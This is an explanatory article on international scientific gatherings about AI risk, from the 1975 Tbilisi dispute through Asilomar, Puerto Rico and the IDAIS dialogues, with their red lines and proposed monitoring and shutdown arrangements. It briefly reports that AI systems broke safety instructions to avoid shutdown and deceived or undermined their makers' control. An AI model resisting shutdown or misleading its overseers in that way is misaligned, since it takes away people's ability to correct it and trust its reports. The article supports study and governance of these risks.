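# Scientific conferences on AI risk and the effect of geopolitical conflict on research cooperation

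## What is a scientific gathering on AI risk, and why hold one across borders?

At a scientific gathering on AI risk, researchers discuss how advanced AI could cause serious harm and what might prevent it. "Advanced AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as the models behind today's chatbots and software agents, and the stronger systems researchers expect to follow. AI safety is the research and practice meant to prevent such harm. Many of these gatherings bring together scientists from countries whose governments are on poor terms, especially the United States and China.

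*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into three groups. Malicious use includes using AI for fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks or help with biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from made-up facts to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from very wide use of AI and include damage to the labour market or to people's ability to make their own choices. Dialogues between rival countries tend to focus on the gravest risks, especially loss of control. From evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time could not yet cause loss of control. By July 2026, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) described growing evidence of AI agents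 violating their instructions, including laboratory cases in which systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

### Four kinds of gathering

| Kind | Who invites | Who pays | Who attends | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open research conference | Nobody: authors submit papers and the public registers | Attendees, sponsors, exhibitors | Researchers from universities and companies | Peer-reviewed papers |
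| Invitation-only workshop | Organisers or a steering committee | Usually the host and its funders | Selected researchers, sometimes officials | A report or a list of research priorities |
| Track 2 dialogue | Senior scientists or non-profit organisations | Ideally, foundations with no political side | Private experts from rival countries | A signed statement, an anonymous summary, or nothing public |
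| Government-appointed panel | Governments | Governments and donors | Experts whom governments nominate or appoint | A scientific assessment |

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is a leading open research conference run by a non-profit foundation. Its 2026 edition takes place in Sydney, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris. It covers all of AI research, so AI safety is one topic among many. Participants present and debate papers that have passed peer review, and they do not have to agree on anything.

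Workshops require more participation. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the Singapore Conference on AI on 26 April 2025, including academics, staff of AI developers, officials and members of civil society groups. They commented, in writing and in person, on a draft that became *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The organisers repeated the process for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), sending the draft to a 14-member steering committee and all participants. Both texts were meant to collect points of broad consensus. The method works well for that, but readers learn little about where the participants disagreed.

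In a Track 2 dialogue, private experts from countries at odds with each other talk without officials present. The main example for AI risk is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of senior scientists, mainly from China and Western countries. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting in October 2023, according to the organisers' announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The participants issued a consensus statement, a short text recording what they agreed on, with recommendations for governments and AI developers.

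Government-appointed panels write scientific assessments, which summarise existing research for governments. The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the United Nations panel in February 2026, and they serve in a personal capacity. Germany, Japan, Spain and the private Omidyar Network Fund contributed to the panel's costs. Such panels usually do not give advice. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations. The co-chairs of the UN panel also declined to make any, because they thought it would politicise the evidence (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

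The different kinds of gathering involve some of the same people. All four convenors of the first IDAIS meeting sit on the Singapore steering committee. All four also worked on the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio as chair and the other three as senior advisers, and Bengio co-chairs the UN panel. The Singapore texts also draw on the *International AI Safety Report*. Agreement among the documents is therefore weaker evidence of a worldwide scientific consensus than agreement among four separate groups would be.

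### The tracks and the Chatham House Rule

The word "track" comes from diplomacy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that runs dialogues on nuclear and biological risks, defines Track 1 as direct talks between governments. Track 1.5 talks are less formal and bring together officials and outside experts. Track 2 is for non-governmental experts only.

Dialogues between the United States and China provide examples of all three tracks. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that an official (Track 1) AI dialogue between the two countries was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have held a Track 2 dialogue on AI in national security. NTI's example of Track 1.5 is a US-China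 dialogue on nuclear strategy that ran from 2004 to 2019 and brought think-tank experts together with retired and serving officials.

Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers, point out that "private" participants in Track 2 may have close professional ties to their governments as long as they speak for themselves. They expected Chinese participants to have closer ties, on average, than American ones. Closer ties may limit what a Chinese scientist can say at a meeting, but they may also help its message reach officials in Beijing afterwards.

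Dialogues of this sort often run under the Chatham House Rule, named after a London institute for international affairs. RFF's *Chatham House Rule* dates the rule's formal adoption to 1927. In Chatham House's words, participants are "free to use the information received", but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant. Organisers who want more secrecy can hold a meeting off the record instead.

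Guest and colleagues recommend the rule for Track 2 dialogues on AI safety because people talk more freely under it, and because it keeps a useful proposal from becoming controversial because of who made it. They also think the rule reduces accountability and could do more harm than good in meetings between governments. Some organisers go further and keep the participant list private. Guest and colleagues are undecided about this, because it protects people from political attack at home but deprives the meeting of the credibility that well-known names bring.

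As a result, outsiders who want to know whether such meetings work cannot trace who changed whose mind. They have to rely on published statements, anonymous summaries and the recollections of participants, most of whom think well of the meetings.

### Why meet across borders?

Organisers and supporters give three reasons. Each is a claim about cause and effect, and each could turn out to be wrong.

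One reason to hold these gatherings across borders is that the risks cross borders. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, relay the argument that a cyberattack shutting down much of China's manufacturing would disrupt the whole world as the COVID pandemic did. Another reason is that AI development is highly concentrated. By estimates that the United Nations panel cites, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%, and companies in these two countries build almost all the leading general-purpose models. Everyone else is exposed to what a few developers do. The September 2024 IDAIS statement, which appeared in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, therefore proposes global standards, with market access depending on compliance.

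A government can regulate the developers on its own territory without consulting foreign researchers, and where countries' rules have to match, officials, not scientists, must agree on them. The argument for scientists to meet therefore depends on their contact changing what developers or governments do.

Another reason to meet is that some knowledge is easier to share in person than in papers. The founders of IDAIS wanted to build agreement on what the risks are, what the terms mean and what counts as evidence, though not necessarily on policy. Agreeing on terms is difficult. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) contrasts the approach of Canada, the United States, Britain and the European Union, which is rooted in rights and democratic values, with that of China, which defines risk more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social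 stability and national security. Two researchers can therefore both call for "safe" AI and mean different things. Guest and colleagues suggest that when people meet in person, a facilitator can notice when they are talking past each other, and experts can draw up a common glossary.

Some evidence suggests, however, that text and video calls can do part of what meeting in person does. The UN panel wrote its first report in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 virtual ones. In July 2026, participants in a dialogue among policy experts said that views of AI risk were converging across international forums. They attributed this partly to the UN panel's report and the *International AI Safety Report*, which anyone can read without attending a meeting. Neither observation is decisive, since the people who wrote those reports had been talking to each other for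 months and in some cases years.

If conversation is a better way to share knowledge, it is presumably also a better way to share knowledge that shouldn't spread. Guest and colleagues worry that participants could pass on insights into how to build more powerful systems, which might speed up development or spread dangerous know-how. They advise participants to keep discussion conceptual and agree in advance not to share technical specifics. That precaution may well remove some of the detail that made meeting in person attractive.

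The third reason is to build trust. Future agreements on AI, whether treaties or a system for reporting incidents, would need each side to believe that the other will keep its word. Guest and colleagues call dialogues a possible "stepping stone" towards such agreements. In their account, a published summary showing that experts in both countries worry about the same dangers makes it harder for either side to excuse its own inaction by assuming that the other will do nothing. The Straits Times quotes George Chen, of the advisory firm The Asia Group, who expects substance from the official US-China talks "only after mutual trust is built".

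Supporters of unofficial talks credit them with influencing governments. MacCarthy and Schonander, who advocate further talks, credit the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue with helping to prepare the meeting of US and Chinese officials on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Ya-Qin Zhang, a founder of the IDAIS series, credits its statements in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* with informing policy in many countries, including China. The unofficial talks came before the official ones but did not necessarily cause them, since a thaw between the two governments could have produced both.

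The Korea Times opinion article *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) argues that Washington and Beijing don't need to trust each other, only to see enough of each other's fears and precautions to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness. If so, a dialogue can succeed even when the participants still distrust each other, and judging it only by signed agreements would miss its effect. Meetings can also damage trust at home. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders may see participants as dealing improperly with an adversary, which would harm their careers and their cause. The source of funding can add to this danger. The Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear arms, seem to have lost credibility in the United States because much of their money came from a businessman with a pro-communist reputation.

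### How conflict reaches a conference

Because of war and rivalry, some people are legally banned from conferences, some face practical obstacles to attending, and others choose to stay away. In March 2026, for example, a dispute at NeurIPS over a legal matter quickly turned into a boycott.

Legal bans forbid certain dealings with specific people or organisations, such as those on US sanctions lists. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that on 23 March the foundation behind NeurIPS released a handbook that required paper submissions to comply with US sanctions. The handbook linked to a government search tool that covered far more restrictions than the conference had to observe. NeurIPS (2026) later apologised, blamed a miscommunication with its legal team and corrected the link.

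By then Chinese institutions had reacted. On 25 March the China Computer Federation, the country's professional society for computing, called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or provide academic services to it. Two days later, the China Association for Science and Technology announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would take no more applications to fund attendance at NeurIPS 2026 and would no longer count papers accepted there as representative achievements in applications for its own project funding. Jiang Nan, an associate professor in Illinois who had reviewed for the conference since 2020, declined to review in 2026. No law required these decisions. Hosts can likewise decide to reject papers from a particular country's scientists or not to invite them.

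Practical obstacles are probably easier to overlook. NeurIPS's *Visa Information 2026* (2026) says that each host government alone decides who may enter. The wait for a US visa interview varies widely, and even a visa does not guarantee admission at the border. People who apply for a visa only after their workshop paper is accepted will very likely get no decision before the conference starts. People from many countries that are not in conflict with the host face these obstacles too, so an absence is not in itself evidence of geopolitical conflict. Political and practical causes can also overlap. The association's decision to stay away, for example, is a practical obstacle for a student who depended on its travel money, but a list of attendees would show only that the student did not come.

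Some of the four kinds of gathering are more exposed to geopolitical conflict than others. An open conference handles fees, papers and visa letters for many people, and rules can restrict any of these. A small dialogue can move to a country on good terms with both sides; Guest and colleagues suggest Singapore or Switzerland. A panel can do most of its work online, but governments can dispute its membership. When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel by 117 votes to 2, the United States voted against, calling the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Ukraine abstained. Its representative supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, citing close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

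## How did conferences on AI risk begin, and who came?

AI researchers were arguing about who could attend their conferences decades before they held any on the risks of AI. The dispute concerned the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), held in Tbilisi, in Soviet Georgia, in September 1975. The 148 papers in ML Anthology's *IJCAI 1975* (1975) cover topics such as robot vision and question answering, so the dispute was about a general AI conference rather than one on AI safety. Most people at the early conferences on AI risk worked in the United States or Britain.

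### Tbilisi, 1975

John McCarthy of Stanford University, a member of the conference committee, described the affair a few weeks later in *Participation of a Would-Be Emigrant in a Scientific Conference* (1975). In 1973 a Soviet delegation had offered to host the next conference. The committee doubted that its informal habits would suit the Soviet Union, but the delegation agreed that Patrick Winston of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) would have full control of the programme and that people from every country could come. The committee knew of an Israeli who had been invited to an earlier conference but had not been given a visa. Nobody asked whether Soviet citizens would be free to attend. The committee chose the Soviet Union by eight votes to three for Japan and one for West Germany.

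About a year before the conference, Jack Minker of the University of Maryland proposed moving it because of how the Soviet Union treated dissidents and people who wanted to emigrate. The organisers refused, saying nothing had changed since they chose the site. Minker then proposed a panel and invited Alexander Lerner, a prominent Moscow researcher in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Lerner had lost his job in 1971 after trying to emigrate to Israel. In May 1975 the New York Times reported that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had told Lerner he could not go to Tbilisi. Minker wrote to AI researchers again and got about 500 cards in favour of moving the conference.

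The committee decided to go. On 27 July Clowes, Earnest and colleagues (1975) wrote to the Soviet Academy of Sciences that they had urged colleagues to come to Tbilisi, but that there would be a public protest there if Lerner could not take part. They had not publicised the threat, so the Soviet side could still give way without seeming to do so under pressure. Over breakfast on the morning the conference opened, the Georgian host proposed that Lerner take part as a guest, not as a member of the Soviet delegation, if he and the foreign organisers discouraged political activity. They agreed, and the panel went ahead in a crowded room. According to McCarthy, no scientist in Lerner's position had taken part in a scientific meeting in the Soviet Union before.

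The deal helped only Lerner. Isai and Grigory Goldstein, two brothers from Tbilisi, had also lost their jobs for trying to emigrate. They came to Lerner's panel, where one of them asked a question and gave his country as Israel. The KGB detained them the next day. Some participants wanted to move a session to the brothers' home, but the committee declined because the Soviet side had kept its word about Lerner. Less than a week before the conference, the Soviet embassy in Washington refused a visa to the only Israeli who tried to attend, and he gave up despite later assurances from Moscow.

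Accounts differ on why the authorities let Lerner in. According to *AI & State Security, Sept ’75 (37.10)* (1975), a report in the Soviet dissidents' underground journal A Chronicle of Current Events, the committee polled the members of the association behind the conference. Of the 300 who replied, 200 wanted to move the conference or stay away if the invited scientists could not attend, and the authorities relented once the committee announced this result. The July letter is better evidence because the committee members wrote it themselves at the time, and in it they rejected both a move and a boycott. Minker's campaign may still have helped by making the committee's milder threat more believable.

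McCarthy thought the committee's unity had been decisive, with its members willing to demonstrate but equally keen to avoid any incident if Lerner got in. He called his conclusions tentative. He never found out who had made the final Soviet decision, and he expected that some of the circumstances would not recur. The success in Tbilisi did not get Lerner out of the country. According to JTA's *Scientists Ask for Lerner's Permit*, Soviet officials named him among eight people who would never receive permission to leave, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl later circulated a petition for him in the 1980s.

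### A panel at Asilomar and a conference in Oxford

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, commissioned a panel of AI researchers to study the long-term future of their field. AAAI asked the panel to address the "myths and potential realities" of public anxieties, so correcting those fears was arguably part of its job. After several months of emails and phone calls, 19 of the 25 members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists them. The only two members from outside North America and Europe, Toru Ishida of Kyoto University and Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University in Israel, did not attend.

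Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel was sceptical about the gravest risks, including large-scale loss of control and an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. The members who studied these fears suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. They also saw value in research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". Members who looked at nearer-term problems took misuse more seriously. They imagined malicious software that learns about its victims over a long time and then acts in secret, though Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case at the time.

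Horvitz and Selman gave two reasons for meeting at Asilomar. It was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", and molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They admired the biologists for taking responsibility for their own field and hoped to write a report as crisp as theirs.

The two chairs also pointed out where the comparison failed. The biologists had just gained the ability to modify genetic material, had paused some of their experiments and needed to decide quickly how to proceed. AI researchers had not paused any work, and many found their field's progress disappointingly slow.

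Biologists could also sort experiments by danger and require stricter laboratory containment for the riskier ones, while AI researchers had no comparable way to sort their work. Much of the DNA research depended on public money, so funders could enforce the rules. Companies have since taken the lead in developing advanced AI, and an agreement among scientists does not bind their employers.

The philosopher Müller calls a meeting in Oxford in December 2012 the first conference on the risks of AI. He organised it with Nick Bostrom, whose Future of Humanity Institute hosted it alongside a technical conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. The meeting was meant to get AGI researchers and philosophers talking to each other, according to Oxford University's *Conference to examine dangers of artificial intelligence*. The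 organisers put out an open call for papers, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*.

The main product was a special journal issue, *Risks of artificial general intelligence* (Müller, 2014), with papers on subjects including past predictions about AI and the limits of machine ethics. The Logic List announced Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, as one of the keynote speakers. She had been at Asilomar in 2009 and later attended the 2015 and 2017 conferences.

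### Puerto Rico, 2015

In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a talk in January 2015, Selman recalled that in 2009 the warnings about AI risk had come from outside the field and seemed alarmist to people in it. He said a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work.

Selman gave that talk at a conference that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) shows that the scientific committee included both chairs of the AAAI panel and the three founders of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, contributed funding. About 80 people came. Sessions covered economics, law, the arrival of human-level AI and the intelligence explosion, and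 each full day included more than two hours for informal discussion on the beach.

The organisers kept the press out and promised not to share anyone's talks or statements without permission. They called this the Chatham House Rule, but they published a list of participants and a group photograph, which a strict reading of the rule would forbid. These records have helped later researchers by showing who attended.

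The conference led to an open letter and a list of research priorities. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Max Tegmark of MIT and Daniel Dewey of Oxford wrote the first drafts, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. The letter called for research to make AI more robust and beneficial, and it soon had more than 5,000 signatures. Elon Musk, who attended the conference, then gave $10 million for such research. The Future of Life Institute received nearly 300 applications and awarded about $7 million to 37 teams that July.

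In *2015*, the institute's review of the year, Conn (2015) wrote that few AI researchers had thought about safety before the conference and that "essentially everyone" there had signed the letter by the end. But Conn worked for the institute, and signing a call for more research takes little effort. The grants are better evidence of a change, because the winners had to spend time on the subject. Still, people can apply for money without being persuaded, so the number of applications doesn't show how many people the conference persuaded.

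### Asilomar, 2017

In January 2017 the institute held a larger conference at Asilomar. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) describes a workshop for the grant winners followed by two and a half days of talks and panels. Researchers from DeepMind, Facebook, IBM and Apple discussed human-level AI on the same panel. This time the institute also wanted to find out whether AI researchers shared a vision for AI, and to write principles that nearly all the participants could support.

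The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the conference's principles were written. The organisers first collected opinions from existing reports and condensed them into a draft list. They surveyed the participants before the conference and revised the list. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles, added new ones and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then asked all the participants how much they supported each version and kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants.

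A threshold that high favours wording that people can read in different ways. One principle says that, because there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with it as a scientist but disliked its apparent implication that superhuman AI might come very soon, which he thought a distraction from job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took the principle as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible and to prepare for that. Both men signed, so their agreement on the wording is not evidence that they understood the risk in the same way.

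The last of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* is that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) should benefit "all humanity rather than one state or organization". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended the conference for a Cambridge research centre, said afterwards that he looked forward to "more partners from around the world" (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference*).

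Organisers still use the Asilomar site and conference format. In April 2026 more than 100 experts met there to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog et al., 2026) sets out seven principles, one of which is that AI governance must include the whole world. The conference secretariat adopted the principles based on the discussions, so there is no measure of how many participants supported them.

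### Where the participants worked

The Future of Life Institute published short biographies of participants at both of its conferences, in *The Future of AI* (2015) and *Participants & Attendees* (2017), so participants can be counted by affiliation. The figures below count each person in the country of their main employer at the time. Where a biography gives no location, the figures use the country where the organisation is based.

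| Country of affiliation | Puerto Rico, 2015 | Asilomar, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 53 | about 100 |
| United Kingdom | 19 | 30 |
| China | 0 | 1 |
| Russia | 0 | 0 |
| Ukraine | 0 | 0 |
| Elsewhere or unclear | 5 | about 18 |
| Total biographies | 77 | 149 |

The United States and Britain together account for 94% of the biographies in 2015 and about 87% in 2017. The only person counted under China is Andrew Ng, who was chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu and also taught at Stanford. Neither list has anyone whose main post was at a Chinese university.

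Assigning some attendees to a country required judgement. Laurent Orseau's 2015 biography lists both a post in France and a newer one at DeepMind, and he is counted under Britain. Francesca Rossi is counted under Italy in 2015, when she was on sabbatical at Harvard, and under the United States in 2017, when she was on leave from Padua to work for IBM. Counting a few such people under a different country would not change the overall pattern.

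The lists themselves are a bigger source of error. The caption of the 2015 group photograph names seven people who have no biography, including the writer Sam Harris. Google's co-founder Larry Page is on the 2017 participant list but has no biography, and the caption of that year's photograph has only a question mark for one person. A few people with biographies may not have come. So a participant from China, Russia or Ukraine may be missing, but there can't have been many.

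Counting participants by affiliation also misses personal ties. Fuxin Li, who is counted under the United States for 2017, had earned a doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, had worked for Baidu, and Martina Kunz of Cambridge had studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Alexander Tamas, an investor who helped sponsor the conference, had been a managing director of the Russian internet company Mail.ru Group. Some participants therefore knew Chinese or Russian institutions well, although almost nobody at the conference worked for one.

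The zeros are most likely due to the organisers, who were mostly in the United States and Britain, inviting people they knew or had heard of, rather than to conflict. However, the biographies do not show who declined an invitation or could not get a visa. If a conference series had no participants from Russia or Ukraine before the full-scale invasion of 2022, it cannot be used to measure a fall in their attendance afterwards.

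### The first large meetings in China

Conferences on AGI reached China before conferences on AGI risk did. After the Oxford conference, the next annual AGI conference was due to be held in Beijing from 31 July to 3 August 2013, according to a comment under *2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available*. The Future of Humanity Institute, which was busy with new projects, planned no conference for the following winter.

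In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute with government backing, held a forum on AI safety at its annual conference, which was one of the first large AI conferences in China to have one. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, spoke by video link. This let Western speakers address a Chinese audience without a visa or a flight, but they missed the kind of informal conversation for which the Puerto Rico organisers had set aside their afternoons. The first IDAIS meeting, four months later, took place in person.

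## How do scientists from rival countries meet to discuss AI risk?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) held five meetings between October 2023 and April 2026, alternating between Europe and China. A few dozen people, most of them scientists from China and North America, usually spend two to four days together and sign a statement. They discuss AI safety, not AI research in general.

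FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, organised the first meeting together with the Ditchley Foundation and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum has hosted the others, each time with local partners. It began as a FAR.AI project and is now independent, though FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on its board (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025). Fynn Heide, one of the forum's two founders, previously co-wrote the guide for organisers by Guest and colleagues.

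| Meeting | Hosts | Signatories | China | US and Canada | Europe | Singapore | No affiliation given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | FAR.AI, CHAI, Ditchley Foundation | 19 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | 24 | 13 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | 31 | 11 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
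| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | 32 | 15 | 11 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | The four founders and others | – | – | – | – | – |

The numbers are counts from IDAIS's published signatory lists, grouped by the country of each person's listed institution. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, is listed without an institution and is counted under China. Ya-Qin Zhang is missing from the Venice list, although he convened the meeting and FAR.AI shows him as a signatory, so the true figure for Venice is probably 32.

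According to IDAIS, the Safe AI Forum takes no money from companies that develop AI. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum operating expenses* lists two grants totalling $1,167,513 for the forum's policy work. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for IDAIS itself. Neither foundation breaks the money down by meeting. Both are American, and Open Philanthropy made its grants under a programme on the potential risks of advanced AI, so at least one funder already thought the risks deserved attention.

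### The Venice meeting, step by step

The organisers have described the Venice meeting in more detail than the others. The four founders of the series convened it at Casa dei Tre Oci, a palazzo provided by the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank.

At the previous meeting, in Beijing, the participants had agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross. In Venice they wanted to work out how to enforce them. The first day's sessions covered early-warning thresholds, government AI safety institutes, international governance and verification (ways to check that developers and governments are telling the truth about safety).

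According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the participants spent the first half of the event turning these discussions into a statement, which they then presented to policy experts, including former heads of state, who joined for the second half. The whole group discussed how governments and others could carry out the proposals. Some of the policy experts also signed the statement, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, who arrived on the second day. The statement came out in English and Chinese.

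In their accounts, the organisers do not explain how they chose the guests, who wrote the first draft or which proposals failed. However, two published versions of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) differ in a way that suggests bargaining, or at least late editing. In Noema's version, new funds for safety research should eventually reach a third of all spending on AI research and development. In an archived copy of the official text, the target is only "a significant fraction".

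At both the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, scientists talked among themselves before they met people in power. On the second day in Beijing, they presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI start-up 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' report, says the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but does not name them, and expressing enthusiasm did not commit them to anything.

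### From shutdown rules to red lines

At the first meeting, the scientists asked governments to register advanced models, monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits of leading developers. They also wanted red lines. In the passage quoted in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, operators must shut down every copy of a system at once if it crosses a red line. The scientists did not yet list the red lines, and they later used the term to mean something different.

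They did so five months later. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five:

- No system should be able to copy itself, or improve itself, unless people explicitly approve and help. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability also counts.
- No system should act to gain undue power or influence.
- No system should make it substantially easier to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
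- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that do serious financial damage or equivalent harm.
- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

Most of these lines limit what a system is able to do, so developers could in principle test for them before release. But the line on power limits what a system does, which may become clear only once people are using it. The signatories left "unduly", "substantially" and "consistently" undefined. They recognised that somebody still had to turn the lines into practical tests, and wanted this done before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing them.

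To enforce the lines, governments would register models and training runs above a certain size or capability. An international audit would check whether each country's rules met a global standard, and access to world markets would depend on the result. Developers would have the burden of proving that their systems would not cross the lines. The signatories also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

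### The Venice proposals

In Venice the signatories proposed three arrangements to put the red lines into practice.

One proposal was a set of agreements on emergencies. Each country would have an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents, and a new international body would bring these authorities together. The authorities would agree on minimum measures, such as registering models, reporting incidents, preparing contingency plans and setting tripwires (warning signs, agreed in advance, that trigger a response).

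The "safety assurance framework" for developers relies on early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince scientists that the design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or release. Monitoring would continue after release, and automatic checks would shut the model down if it ran in conditions the safety case did not cover.

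The signatories also asked for research on verification, including independent audits, software that records what a developer has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They wanted governments to be able to check developers' claims, and perhaps eventually each other's. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University likewise wants Chinese and American scientists to develop independent checks that do not expose trade secrets or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

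In *Leading AI Scientists Warn AI Could Escape Control at Any Moment*, Al-Sibai found the Venice statement detailed about remedies but relatively vague about what the risks are and how they might arise. This is a fair criticism of the statement on its own. The Beijing list, which the Venice signatories refer to, is more specific about the dangers but also doesn't explain how they would arise.

### Shanghai and London

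The Shanghai meeting was about deception, the last item on the Beijing list. The earlier statements had mostly treated the gravest risks as lying in the future. In Shanghai the signatories wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their makers' attempts to control them, and they gave examples. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes this as the main change and much of the rest as a repetition of earlier statements. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, is well informed but not an outsider, since its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement.

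The signatories also changed what they asked for. They still wanted developers to carry out safety checks. According to NetEase, a Chinese internet company, these were to include outside assessments and a way to switch a model off at any time. The signatories now wanted red lines that were verifiable and concerned behaviour, with an international body to coordinate standards. The emphasis on research into systems that are "safe by design", meaning safe from the start, was more or less new.

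In London, from 17 to 19 April 2026, the participants shifted their focus from AI systems that escape control to people who misuse them. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises their warning that within a year, groups and individuals with very little technical capacity would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. Unlike most of what IDAIS has published, this forecast has a date, so readers can check it in April 2027.

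Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text in both languages. The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to make this legally binding. Developers would give trusted defenders early access to fix vulnerabilities before a wider release. To guard against biological attacks, the signatories called for compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. They also wanted developers to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

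The London text does not mention red lines. In 2024 the signatories wanted no system to be able to carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own. Two years later they described systems that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and asked developers to control who could use them. They mentioned loss of control only as a future danger. Attacks by criminals and terrorists are probably also easier for rivals to discuss, because both governments can oppose them without accusing each other.

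### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's process, in which participants comment on a draft, is larger than IDAIS but seeks a narrower agreement, covering what researchers should study but not what governments should do. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, by Singapore officials, calls the consensus a "living document", to be revised as technology changes.

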